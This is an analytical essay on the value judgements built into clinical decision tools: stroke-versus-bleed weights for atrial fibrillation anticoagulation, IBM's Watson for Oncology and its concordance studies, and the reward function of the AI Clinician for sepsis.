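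*Estimating the Stroke Risk Threshold for Initiating Non-Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulation* (Winstén, Langén and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly risk of stroke without treatment at roughly 0.4% for a CHA2DS2-VA score of 0, 1% for a score of 1, 2% for 2 and 3% for 3.

Neither version of the score estimates how the drug will affect the patient's risk of bleeding. Daniel Singer, a physician in Boston, complained in the trade publication MDedge that the guidelines at the time explicitly considered only the risk of ischaemic stroke. Doctors can estimate bleeding risk with a separate score, HAS-BLED, but the cut-off for treatment applies to the stroke score. That cut-off, like any other, still implies a weight for bleeds.

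### Strokes avoided minus weighted bleeds

Singer, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *The net clinical benefit of warfarin anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, used a formula with an explicit weight for bleeds relative to strokes. Warfarin was then the standard anticoagulant.

net clinical benefit = strokes avoided − 1.5 × brain bleeds caused

Both quantities are yearly rates, and "strokes" includes clots that travel to other parts of the body. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the researchers followed 13,559 patients of a Californian health plan for a total of 66,000 person-years. The average net benefit of warfarin was 0.68% a year, equivalent to preventing 0.68 strokes per 100 patients each year without causing any additional bleeds. The benefit varied widely between patients. Scheurer (2009), in *Benefit of warfarin in Afib*, reports no net benefit for patients with 0 or 1 point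 on CHADS2, an older stroke score, and a net benefit of 2.2% a year for those with 4 to 6 points.

According to *Anticoagulants for Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation in Elderly Patients*, the weight of 1.5 reflects the death and disability that followed a brain bleed on the drug, relative to a stroke off it, in this cohort. The weight is partly a measurement, but it also depends on a judgement about how bad disability is compared with death. Counting only deaths would change the result. In a later trial, NEJM Clinician reports, the risk of death was three times as high after a haemorrhagic stroke (a bleed in the brain) as after an ischaemic one.

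Other researchers have used other weights. *The optimal antithrombotic strategy for post-stroke patients with atrial fibrillation* calculates its results with three published weights, 1.5, 2.44 and 3.08. These may differ partly because the groups of patients differed, not because of a disagreement about values. *Reducing age bias in decision analyses of anticoagulation* notes that many analyses use 1.5 and check their results with weights from 1.0 to 2.0, which excludes both 2.44 and 3.08.

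That paper also objects to using one weight for everybody, because the damage a bleed or a stroke does depends on how long the patient would otherwise have lived. For someone with a week to live, any event that means a week in hospital is about equally bad. *Net Clinical Benefit of Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* calls the weights value judgements and asks researchers to report results across a range of plausible weights. An independent older person with fragile blood vessels in the brain may fear another bleed most, while another patient may care most about avoiding a disabling stroke.

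For many patients, though, the choice of weight makes no difference. *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke* (Azoulay, Dell'Aniello and colleagues, 2012) used British general practice records and found that warfarin prevented 0.70 strokes and caused 0.07 brain bleeds per 100 patients a year. The net benefit was 0.63 at a weight of 1, 0.59 at 1.5 and 0.56 at 2. For the average patient in this study, the benefit would disappear only if a brain bleed were ten times as bad as a stroke. *Net clinical benefit of warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, which used a Swedish register of 182,678 patients, likewise found a benefit at a weight of 1.5 for almost everyone except those at very low risk of stroke.

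The weight matters for patients near the cut-off. Suppose that treating a certain kind of patient avoids 0.5 strokes and causes 0.3 brain bleeds per 100 patient-years.

| Weight of a brain bleed | Net benefit per 100 patient-years | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.30 = +0.20 | Treat |
| 1.5 | 0.5 − 0.45 = +0.05 | Treat |
| 2 | 0.5 − 0.60 = −0.10 | Do not treat |
| 2.44 | 0.5 − 0.73 = −0.23 | Do not treat |
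| 3.08 | 0.5 − 0.92 = −0.42 | Do not treat |

The recommendation changes at a weight of 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. Given the same medical evidence, a tool using Singer's weight recommends the drug, while a tool using either of the other two published weights recommends against it.

The recommendation to treat at a weight of 1.5 is also very weak. A net benefit of 0.05 amounts to one stroke avoided in 2,000 patient-years. If the drug caused 0.35 brain bleeds instead of 0.3, the net benefit at that weight would be slightly negative, and few tools can estimate an individual's bleeding risk that precisely.

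### Reading the weight off a cut-off

A clinician can also work backwards. At the cut-off, benefit and harm are supposed to balance, so

implied weight = strokes avoided at the cut-off / brain bleeds caused at the cut-off.

To weigh strokes against bleeds at a score's cut-off, a clinician needs the untreated risk of stroke at that cut-off, the share of strokes that the drug prevents, and the number of brain bleeds it adds in patients at that level of risk. A score normally provides only the first of these, so the clinician has to find the other two elsewhere.

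Winstén and colleagues give estimates of all three for the newer direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs), which have largely replaced warfarin. They assume that a DOAC prevents 68% of strokes in patients whose untreated risk is 6% a year, but only 32% in those whose risk is 1%, and that the percentage changes linearly between these points and follows the same line below 1%. Without treatment, the yearly rate of major bleeding also rises with stroke risk, from 0.9% at a stroke risk of 1% to 2.2% at 6%. The drug multiplies the bleeding rate by 1.91, and 18% of major bleeds are inside the skull. These figures imply roughly the following weights.

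| Cut-off (untreated stroke risk per year) | Strokes avoided per 100 patient-years | Brain bleeds caused per 100 patient-years | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (about 0 points) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 0.65% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 1% (about 1 point) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| 2% (about 2 points) | 0.78 | 0.19 | 4.1 |

If only strokes and brain bleeds count, a tool that recommends a DOAC at 2 points or more therefore treats a brain bleed as about four times as bad as a stroke. One that recommends it at 1 point or more treats a bleed as about twice as bad. Singer's weight of 1.5 would put the cut-off for recommending a DOAC just below 0.7%, between 0 and 1 point.

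These numbers are sensitive to the assumed effect of the drug. If it prevented 65% of strokes at every level of risk, the cut-off of 1% would imply a weight of 4.4 instead of 2.2. Clinicians who believe the older trials would therefore infer a different weight from the same tool than those who believe the newer ones.

Counting only strokes and brain bleeds is also a large assumption, since 82% of major bleeds are outside the skull. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports an experiment in which 152 patients and 164 physicians chose between hypothetical treatments. The patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull. If each such bleed counts as 1/2.6 of a stroke, the 0.67 bleeds that a DOAC adds at a stroke risk of 1% offset 0.26 of the 0.32 strokes avoided. The implied weight of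 a brain bleed then falls from 2.2 to 0.4.

Hardly anyone thinks a brain bleed is less than half as bad as a stroke. A 1% cut-off therefore makes sense only if bleeds outside the skull matter much less than these patients thought, or if the drug works better at low risk than Winstén and colleagues assume.

Developers could spare clinicians most of this arithmetic by showing the flip point next to the recommendation. For the invented patient above, the tool might display "Treatment is better if a brain bleed is less than 1.67 times as bad as a stroke." The doctor could discuss that sentence with the patient, which is hard to do with only the word "treat".

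### Comparing expected QALYs

Another approach is to simulate what happens to patients with and without the drug and compare their average quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Eckman's Atrial Fibrillation Decision Support Tool does this for an individual patient. An earlier simulation by Eckman and colleagues found that a DOAC becomes better than aspirin at a stroke risk of 0.9% a year. According to Winstén and colleagues, this simulation influenced the international guidelines that advise against treatment below about 1%. They consider it outdated because it relied mainly on warfarin data and did not account for the higher risk of bleeding and death among patients at higher risk of stroke.

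Their own model follows simulated 70-year-olds for 20 years in monthly steps, with 10,000 patients in each group. In any month a patient can have a stroke, have a bleed, die, or have no change in health. Each stroke or bleed lowers the quality weight of the patient's remaining life, and more disabling events lower it more.

The starting quality weights come from the general Swedish population, by age, and the losses come from a study of stroke patients' quality of life, so none come from the patient being treated. The model multiplies the starting weight by the fraction of quality of life that remains with a disability. If a patient's starting weight is 0.8 and people with a certain degree of disability have 70% of the quality of life of comparable people without it, the new weight is 0.56.

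The model has no single number like Singer's 1.5. A brain bleed and a stroke that leave a patient equally disabled reduce quality of life by the same proportion, so the model counts bleeds as worse only to the extent that they kill or disable more often. A patient who especially fears brain bleeds has no way to express that. Major bleeds outside the skull lower the quality weight only in the rare cases that cause permanent disability. A frightening week in hospital with a gut bleed therefore counts for almost nothing if the patient recovers, though the Japanese patients apparently thought it should count for more.

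In the main analysis, the two options yield equal QALYs at a stroke risk of 0.65% a year. The threshold is the same when the researchers instead count years alive without a severely disabling event, so the result does not depend much on the exact quality weights. Giving weight to bleeds that heal would probably change it more.

The differences near the tie are tiny.

| Untreated stroke risk per year | QALYs gained over 20 years | QALYs gained over 5 years |
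|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −0.01 | −0.002 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 3% | 1.00 | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.13 QALYs is about seven weeks of full health spread over 20 years, and 0.01 is less than four days. A tool that recommended whichever option had the higher average would give these patients the same "treat" recommendation as someone who stands to gain a whole year.

Winstén and colleagues also varied the estimated effects of the drug within their margins of error. Between stroke risks of 0.5% and 0.9%, the simulations were split about evenly between treatment and no treatment, so they describe a "tipping range" instead of a point. More than 90% of simulations favoured treatment only when the risk exceeded 2.6%.

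A tool could call any difference below some minimum a toss-up and leave the decision to the patient's preferences, but the minimum is a value judgement too. With a minimum of 0.1 QALYs, for example, a patient with a 2% stroke risk gets a firm recommendation if the model covers 20 years and a toss-up if it covers 5.

### How many bleeds patients and physicians would accept

In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001) directly measured how people weigh strokes against bleeds. They interviewed 63 physicians in Nova Scotia who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients who did not have it but were at high risk of developing it after heart failure or a heart attack. They chose patients without atrial fibrillation because people who have already decided about an anticoagulant may adjust their answers to justify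 the decision.

The interviewers used picture charts to show that, without treatment, 12 in 100 patients would have a stroke over two years and 3 would have a severe bleed. Warfarin would reduce the strokes to 4. The interviewers then alternated between high and low numbers of bleeds to find how many extra bleeds each person would accept for this benefit. Patients accepted 17.4 on average and physicians 10.3. Among the patients, 57% accepted 22 extra bleeds, the highest number the researchers asked about.

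Another set of charts fixed the harm of warfarin at 2 extra bleeds and varied the benefit. To prevent one stroke in 100 people, 74% of patients would take warfarin and 38% of physicians would recommend it. The study repeated both exercises for aspirin. Dividing strokes by bleeds gives each group's rough weight for a bleed relative to a stroke.

| Question | Patients | Physicians | Weight of a bleed relative to a stroke |
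|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin causes 2 extra bleeds: fewest strokes it must prevent | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 for patients, 1.25 for physicians |
| Warfarin prevents 8 strokes: most extra bleeds acceptable | 17.4 | 10.3 | 0.46 for patients, 0.78 for physicians |
| Aspirin prevents 3 strokes: most extra bleeds acceptable | 14.7 | 6.7 | 0.20 for patients, 0.45 for physicians |

In every row, physicians gave more weight to bleeds than patients did, and the true gap may be wider. The charts used whole numbers and stopped at 22 extra bleeds, so patients who would have accepted a smaller benefit or more bleeds could not say so.

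These weights are not comparable with Singer's 1.5, because the interviewers described the most common kind of major bleed, a non-fatal one in the gut, and half of the strokes were minor. A patient who accepts 22 gut bleeds to avoid 8 strokes might refuse even a few extra bleeds in the brain.

The weights also differ from row to row. Someone with a fixed weight who accepts 17.4 bleeds to prevent 8 strokes should accept about 6.5 to prevent 3, but patients accepted 14.7. The upper limit of 22 may account for some of this. People may also have settled on a number of bleeds that sounded tolerable and paid less attention to how many strokes would be prevented. A tool based on only one of these questions could end up with a weight twice as high as a tool based on another.

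The study has other weaknesses. One person interviewed all the patients and another interviewed all the physicians, and the patients' interviews took much longer. In a commentary published with the paper, Tom Fahey adds that the patients had never had a stroke or a severe bleed. People who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life and might have accepted fewer bleeds.

Still, answers within both groups ranged from 1 extra bleed to 22. The researchers found no association between patients' answers and their age, sex, income or education. With only 61 patients, they could have missed a modest one, but the results don't support guessing the weight from a patient's record, as a developer might hope to do. Physicians who saw more patients with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeds, so a patient's treatment may depend partly on how experienced the doctor is.

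Devereaux and colleagues also describe a study that compared this kind of direct trade-off with formal decision analysis. The two methods often led to different recommendations for the same patients. When patients saw both results, more than twice as many said they would rely on the trade-off as on the decision analysis. Patients seem to recognise their own preferences more readily in a direct comparison of strokes and bleeds, though a QALY model may be more consistent.

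### What happens when doctors use the tools

Displaying a recommendation does not ensure that doctors follow it. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* describes a Dutch trial with 39 general practitioners and 781 patients with atrial fibrillation. Some doctors saw pop-up messages with the national guideline's recommendation and could dismiss them freely. Others had to write down a reason before dismissing them, and a control group saw no messages. After 11 months, 55% of patients in the intervention group had treatment that matched the guideline, compared with 50% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

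Kunneman and colleagues tested Anticoagulation Choice, a tool that makes no recommendation and leaves any weighing of strokes against bleeds to the conversation between doctor and patient. It calculates the patient's stroke risk from CHA2DS2-VASc and shows it, with and without treatment, as a picture of 100 people. Doctor and patient then use the tool to compare the drugs on bleeding, monitoring, cost, diet and whether a doctor can reverse their effect in an emergency.

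The trial, known as SDM4AFib, ran at five US health systems from 2017 to 2019. It assigned 922 patients at random to a consultation with the tool or to usual care.

Prescribing was nearly the same with and without the tool. Patients and clinicians agreed on the decision in 88% of consultations with the tool and 87% without it. Among the pairs who agreed, 39% had chosen warfarin and 51% a DOAC with the tool, compared with 38% and 51% without it. Only 7 patients in one group and 9 in the other had decided against an anticoagulant.

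The conversations did improve somewhat. Observers scored recordings from 0 to 100 for how much clinicians involved patients, and the average was 33 with the tool and 29 without it. Clinicians were satisfied with 88% of the discussions with the tool and 62% of those without it. Consultations with the tool took about a minute longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

However, patients who used the tool did not understand their own risk much better. Right after the consultation, only 11% of them could state their risk of stroke to within 30% of the calculated figure, compared with 9% in usual care. The discussion started with the issue that mattered most to the patient in just 13% of the consultations with the tool.

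A newer trial, *Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention* (Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), had better results on knowledge. It compared usual care with an aid that patients viewed before the visit, an aid that clinicians used during the visit, and both together. The analysis covered 1,117 patients at six US medical centres.

| | Usual care | Before the visit | During the visit | Both |
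|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement of the patient (0–100) | 32 | 35 | 45 | 44 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 76% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Decisional conflict (0–100, lower is better) | 26 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Clinician reported a DOAC as the choice | 64% | 66% | 68% | 70% |

Decisional conflict measures how uncertain and ill-informed patients feel about their choice. The aid used before the visit improved this measure, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Randomized Clinical Trial to Evaluate an Atrial Fibrillation Stroke Prevention Shared Decision-Making* (2023) tested another digital aid, which also lowered decisional conflict.

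Ozanne and colleagues found no important difference in treatment choice. The share of patients on a DOAC looks slightly higher with the aids, but in usual care more clinicians reported no discussion of the drugs or left the question blank. Agreement between patient and clinician was 76–78% in all four groups.

These trials don't show that patients' preferences make no difference to the decision, because most of the patients were far from the point where preferences could change it. About 79% in SDM4AFib and 71% in the newer trial were reviewing a treatment they had already started. Most also had stroke scores at which the benefit is large. At a stroke risk of 3%, the model by Winstén and colleagues gives a gain of one QALY, which a patient would need unusual values to turn down.

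Kunneman and colleagues suggest studying patients who may find the choice difficult, including those at low to intermediate risk of stroke. For someone with 1 point who has never taken an anticoagulant, a moderate change in the weight given to a bleed can reverse the recommendation. If an aid changed nothing for these patients either, that would be much stronger evidence that patients' values are not affecting prescriptions.

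## Watson for Oncology: recommendations learned from one hospital's doctors

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and marketed it to hospitals around the world in the second half of the 2010s. The program recommended cancer treatments by imitating those specialists. It had no cut-off like that of a stroke score, from which a clinician who knows what an anticoagulant does can work out how much weight the score gives to a brain bleed.

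As Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela explain in *Ethics of medical AI*, Watson for Oncology took the patient's age, cancer type, stage, test results and other illnesses from the medical record. The doctor checked the list and filled in gaps. The software then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It also gave links to published studies and information about side effects.

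To train the program, the specialists gave their preferred treatments for a large number of cases. IBM relied on their opinions partly because, for many patients, no clinical trial matches their case closely enough to show which treatment is best. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) adds that the candidate treatments came from US guidelines and the New York hospital's database, and that IBM kept the scoring method confidential.

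Accounts of the training cases differ. Kim and colleagues write that the program learned from thousands of cases in the hospital's practice. Relying on a press report, Zhang and Zhang (2023) write in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* that the patients were hypothetical and that only a few experts supplied the answers for each type of cancer. The difference matters because records of real cases partly reflect what patients wanted, since patients can refuse a treatment, while answers to hypothetical cases reflect only the doctors' views.

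On either account, nobody had to write down how much extra survival would justify permanent numbness in the hands. The specialists made such judgments each time they chose a treatment, and the program learned only which treatment they chose.

### What an expert's answer leaves out

Doctors who hold different beliefs and weigh outcomes differently can still choose the same treatment. Suppose two doctors agree that oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug, causes lasting nerve damage in the hands and feet of 15 in 100 patients of a certain kind. They disagree about how many cancer recurrences it prevents and how bad nerve damage is compared with a recurrence. Each recommends the drug if the number of recurrences they expect it to prevent per 100 patients is greater than 15 times the weight they give nerve damage, where a recurrence has a weight of 1.

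| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrences prevented per 100 patients, in the doctor's opinion | 5 | 1 |
| Weight of nerve damage relative to a recurrence | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weighted harm per 100 patients | 6 | 3 |
| Recommendation | No oxaliplatin | No oxaliplatin |
| If a new trial shows that the drug prevents 5 recurrences | No oxaliplatin | Oxaliplatin |
| If the patient minds nerve damage half as much as the doctor assumed | Oxaliplatin | No oxaliplatin |

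(The figures are invented.) Both doctors give the program the same training answer, "no oxaliplatin", but doctor A should change it for a patient with different priorities, and doctor B should change it if new evidence appears. A program that has learned only the answer has no information about which doctor's reasons apply.

Kim and colleagues report that Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because of the risk of nerve damage. The New York specialists may have believed that older patients have more nerve damage from the drug, or that a small gain in survival is worth less to someone of 75. A Korean doctor who saw the red label could not tell whether to question the evidence or to ask the patient whether she would accept numb fingers for a small gain in survival.

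More training cases would not solve this problem, because they would only show more precisely where the specialists switch from one treatment to another. Asking each specialist to estimate outcomes as well as choose a treatment could help. Language models tuned on human ratings have a similar problem, since a rating shows which answer someone preferred but not why.

### Agreement with other doctors

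IBM promoted the program largely by pointing out that doctors elsewhere agreed with it. In a post, IBM cites results from the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Centre in Bangalore, which compared the program's output with the decisions of its tumour board, a group of specialists who choose treatments together. The two matched in 96% of lung cancers, 93% of rectal cancers and 81% of colon cancers. Another study at the same hospital reported 93% agreement across 638 breast cancers, a figure that Coiera (2018) examines in *Journal Review*.

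The board had decided on these breast cancer treatments over the previous three years. In 2016 the researchers ran the cases through Watson, and the board then did a second, blinded review of the cases where Watson disagreed with its decisions. The Hospitalist reports that Watson agreed with 79% of the original decisions for 514 cancers that had not spread. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* reports 90% agreement for an early version of the main result and 73% for a separate retrospective analysis, probably the comparison with the original decisions.

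A second review was reasonable, since the standard treatment may have changed in the meantime. But the board reviewed only the disagreements, so its changes of mind could only raise the agreement rate. Some cases that matched at first might have stopped matching if the board had reviewed those too.

Tupasela and Di Nucci summarise Coiera's other criticisms of the study in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (2020). The study left out certain breast cancers, and doctors at the hospital had to extract the data in the form the program needed. The study also measured only whether the program and the doctors agreed, and had no data on whether agreement changed doctors' decisions or patients' health.

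The definition of agreement was also generous, because a case counted as a match if the board's choice appeared under either "recommended" or "for consideration". In Kim and colleagues' study of 69 patients with colorectal cancer at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea, the board's choice was among the recommended treatments for 32 patients (46%). Including the treatments for consideration raised the total to 60 (87%).

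For the other 28 of those 60 patients, the program listed the board's choice but rated another treatment more highly. The board's choices stayed within US guidelines in 97% of cases, and Watson's did in about nine out of ten. They therefore largely agreed on which treatments were defensible but often disagreed on which was best. That ranking is mostly where survival is weighed against toxicity and cost, and the higher figure does not reflect it.

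Other results from South Korea varied. HealthExec reports more than 92% agreement in a study of lung cancer, but only 80% for stage 3 non-small cell cancers. Tupasela and Di Nucci cite several pilot studies with agreement of around 40%. They also describe a pilot at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, where doctors tested Watson on 31 virtual patients. About 30% of the recommendations matched Danish practice, 30% were somewhat similar and 30% were completely different.

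### Why the doctors disagreed

Some disagreements resulted from cost or availability. In Incheon, both Watson and the board recommended regorafenib for certain patients with advanced rectal cancer, but some received an older drug because regorafenib was expensive and the national insurance did not cover it. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* describes a Chinese review in which economic constraints were also the main reason for disagreement. In Thailand, much of the disagreement was due to regional guidelines. Tupasela and Di Nucci point out that some drugs are approved in one country but not in another.

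The Danish doctors objected to the evidence itself. One told Tupasela and Di Nucci that the American specialists gave weight to US studies that European doctors would discard. Deciding how far to trust a flawed study involves judging which mistakes would be worse, so the disagreement seems to be about more than facts.

*Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy* says that disagreement in the Indian study may have reflected patients' other illnesses, their preferences and the support they had at home. The Indian researchers also mentioned differences in how doctors treat older patients. If the board took a patient's wishes into account and Watson did not, disagreement could be a sign of good care.

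In Incheon, the cancer's stage was the only factor that clearly predicted disagreement. Watson and the board agreed less often in stages II, IIIC and IV and when the chemotherapy was palliative. Agreement did not differ significantly between patients under and over 70, despite the program's advice on oxaliplatin, but a study of 69 people could easily miss such a difference.

Values may have mattered more in some of these stages. Chemotherapy after surgery for stage II colon cancer usually offers a small benefit, and palliative treatment means choosing between more time and fewer side effects. Watson recommended monitoring alone for stage II patients whose tumours had a genetic feature that made the standard drugs less useful, even when other signs pointed to a high risk of recurrence. Kim and colleagues say that most clinicians might give these high-risk patients chemotherapy anyway. Those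 clinicians may doubt the studies or think a small chance of benefit is worth the side effects.

Tupasela and Di Nucci note that when the program and the doctors disagree, the program may lack some evidence, its calculation may be wrong, or different values may be involved. Readers cannot tell from an agreement rate which of these explains a mismatch. A match is no easier to interpret, since the program and the doctors could both be choosing the worse treatment.

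Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish between handing a task to software because it does the task better and doing so because it saves time. High agreement between the program and local doctors could support using it to save time, if those doctors are good. It cannot show that the program does the task better, because a program that is better than the experts has to disagree with them sometimes. A biopsy can often show whether diagnostic software was right, but treatment recommendations have no comparable standard.

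Agreement between doctors also cannot show that a recommendation suits the patient. In the lung cancer survey described earlier, staff were much less willing than patients to add chemotherapy. Two tumour boards that shared the staff's views could agree perfectly and still misjudge what many of their patients would want.

### Unsafe advice and the end of the product

In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that, according to Di Nucci and colleagues, suggested Watson had often given "unsafe and incorrect" advice. Zhang and Zhang blame Watson's training, which used hypothetical patients and relied on a few experts instead of guidelines or solid evidence.

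Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives a rate. Unsafe advice is also more likely to reflect mistakes about outcomes than unusual values, because no reasonable preference would justify a plainly dangerous treatment. But if only two or three experts supplied the answers for a type of cancer, the values of one unusually cautious specialist could have affected the advice for patients in every hospital that used the program.

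Rigshospitalet decided not to adopt Watson, partly because of the poor agreement, and the Korean hospitals with low agreement also showed little interest in it. In China, however, more than 70 institutions had introduced it by 2018. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division that made Watson for Oncology, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Did Watson bring back paternalism?

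The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, used Watson to argue that treatment software could revive an older style of medicine in which the doctor decides what is good for the patient. In shared decision-making, the patient's values help to determine which treatment is best. Watson ranked the treatments before anyone asked about those values, so the patient could only react to a finished list. McDougall also worried that doctors and patients would take the computer's list as the correct answer and overlook the value judgements in it.

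She proposed "value-flexible" design, in which the software ranks treatments according to the patient's own goals. This could improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors to ask about goals they often fail to discuss.

Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall confuses artificial intelligence with machine learning, and that calling Watson AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. This objection does little to weaken McDougall's argument, which concerns a ranking with fixed values and would apply equally to a printed chart.

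He also objects that machine learning is particularly well suited to personal recommendations, since it can handle far more information about a patient than a busy oncologist can. He says a general argument about medical AI should not rest on one version of one company's product. He is right about the technology in general, and a later tool for choosing antidepressants does take the patient's own weights. McDougall's criticism still applies to Watson, however. Doctors in Incheon entered information such as age, tumour stage, mutations and earlier treatment, but nothing about what the patient wanted.

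The program had no separate weight for toxicity that a patient's answer could change, so adding a question about preferences would not have been enough. The specialists would have had to go through the cases again for patients with different priorities, such as one who wants to live as long as possible and one who needs to keep the feeling in her hands for work.

Di Nucci also argues that Watson supplied evidence-based advice, while the doctor and patient still made the decision. He adds that doctors have always presented patients with ranked options, so the problem is not new. He worries that including the patient's wishes in the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

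The evidence from Incheon partly supports him. The board made the final decision, often departed from the program's top category, and explained both rankings and its own reasons to the patients. Nothing in the study suggests that the board deferred blindly to the program, though a less experienced team might have deferred more. Seeing two expert rankings side by side may also have shown some patients that there was a choice to make.

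Watson's green label for a recommended treatment reflects a judgement about which side effects are worth accepting, so the advice was never purely medical. A doctor's own ranking reflects such a judgement too, but the patient can ask the doctor about it. In a later chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues similarly warn that a doctor who answers "It's what Watson recommends" refers the patient to an authority she cannot question. They also argue, much as McDougall did earlier, that IBM made one contested goal the default when it chose disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning.

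Disease-free survival was probably not the program's only goal, though. McDougall says Watson ranks treatments by this measure and so favors longer life, but a ranking based on survival alone would not reject a drug because of nerve damage. The specialists' views on toxicity seem to have shaped the results as well. Her claim that the program's values were hidden is therefore more convincing than her account of what they were.

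In her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall denies that she was predicting disaster and repeats that such systems bring both risks and opportunities. Debrabander and Mertes try to make the dispute more precise in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021), using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy (how people reach their decisions) and practical autonomy (whether they can act effectively on them). They argue that the way Watson presents its results may affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produces knowledge may affect practical autonomy. For example, a green label might discourage a patient from thinking about her own priorities, while gaps in Watson's training could keep a suitable treatment off the list.

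Debrabander and Mertes also propose measuring value-congruence, a term from research on patient decision aids for how well the chosen treatment fits what the patient cares about. Researchers could ask patients about their priorities before the consultation, then compare the fit with and without the software. This would test McDougall's worry much more directly than measuring agreement with a tumour board. A trial would need enough patients facing a close choice, since the anticoagulant trials showed that a tool can change very little when one option is clearly better for almost everyone.

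## The AI Clinician for sepsis: what its reward function values

Watson for Oncology copied the treatments that specialists chose, without learning what happened to the patients. Reinforcement learning also uses the outcomes. Developers have to write a reward function that assigns scores, and the program looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total. Anyone who reads the function can see what it counts, which was impossible with Watson.

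The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It recommends doses of two treatments for adults in intensive care with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, while too much fluid builds up in the body and can lead to organ failure. Doctors disagree about the right balance, and practice varies widely.

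### Learning from hospital records

A program cannot try out doses on patients to see what happens, so the AI Clinician learned from what doctors had already done. Komorowski and colleagues used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US teaching hospital, four-fifths of them for training. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into 4-hour blocks, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
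2. They grouped similar blocks into 750 patient states. The program treats all patients in the same state as identical.
3. They sorted the treatment in each block into 25 combinations, from five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor, including none.
4. They estimated how often each combination led from one state to another, and eventually to survival or death.
5. The program calculated which combination had the highest expected score in each state, assuming that the best treatment would also follow in later blocks.

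The last step works backwards from the outcome. Suppose one dose leads half of the patients to a state with 90% survival and the other half to a state with 60% survival, for an average survival of 75%. If another dose leads all of them to a state with 80% survival, the program recommends the second dose. It repeats this calculation for all the states until the recommendations stop changing.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors in those records had given. The doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and the program recommended them 30% of the time.

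### A score for survival

At the end of each record, the program received 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost 100 points if the patient had died. Leaving timing aside, a treatment with a survival probability of p therefore has an average score of

100 × p − 100 × (1 − p) = 200p − 100.

The AI Clinician scores a treatment only by the patient's chance of survival. Survival counts as 100 points and death as minus 100, so an 80% chance of survival scores 60 and an 81% chance scores 62. A patient who goes home after four days and one who needs dialysis for life both count as 100. If a higher dose raised survival from 80% to 81% but left ten more survivors in every hundred with a permanent disability, the program would still recommend the higher dose, even for a patient who had told her family that she would not want to live with that disability.

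The training data could do little to correct for this, because the researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment. The program therefore learned mainly from people who were receiving full treatment.

Survival is still easier to defend as a goal in sepsis care than in cancer care. Many patients with severe sepsis are too ill to discuss their priorities, most presumably want to live, and hospitals record deaths more reliably than disability. The goal is harder to defend for a frail patient who could survive only after weeks on organ support.

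When a score counts only survival and death, attitudes to risk also can't change how it ranks treatments. Every utility function that ranks survival higher puts treatments in order of p, the probability of survival, and so does Buchak's risk function, since r(p) rises with p. In the lung cancer example, the shape of the utility curve could change the recommendation because patients might live for many different lengths of time.

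Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, would not help choose between treatments either. If more than 10% of patients die under every available treatment, the worst tenth of outcomes are all deaths, and every treatment scores −100. A risk attitude can change the recommendation only if the reward distinguishes more outcomes, if their timing counts, or if p is uncertain.

### A time preference that nobody chose

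Timing affects how the AI Clinician scores an outcome. Its discount factor is 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value for every 4-hour block before it arrives. A death after 5 blocks scores about −95, and a death after 18 blocks scores about −83. The score for survival falls from about +95 to +83 over the same period.

Programmers use discounting largely because it helps the calculation settle on a stable answer, but it also creates a strong preference for earlier rewards. At 1% per block, a reward loses half its value in about eleven and a half days, though few patients would say that surviving is worth half as much if they learned of it that much later.

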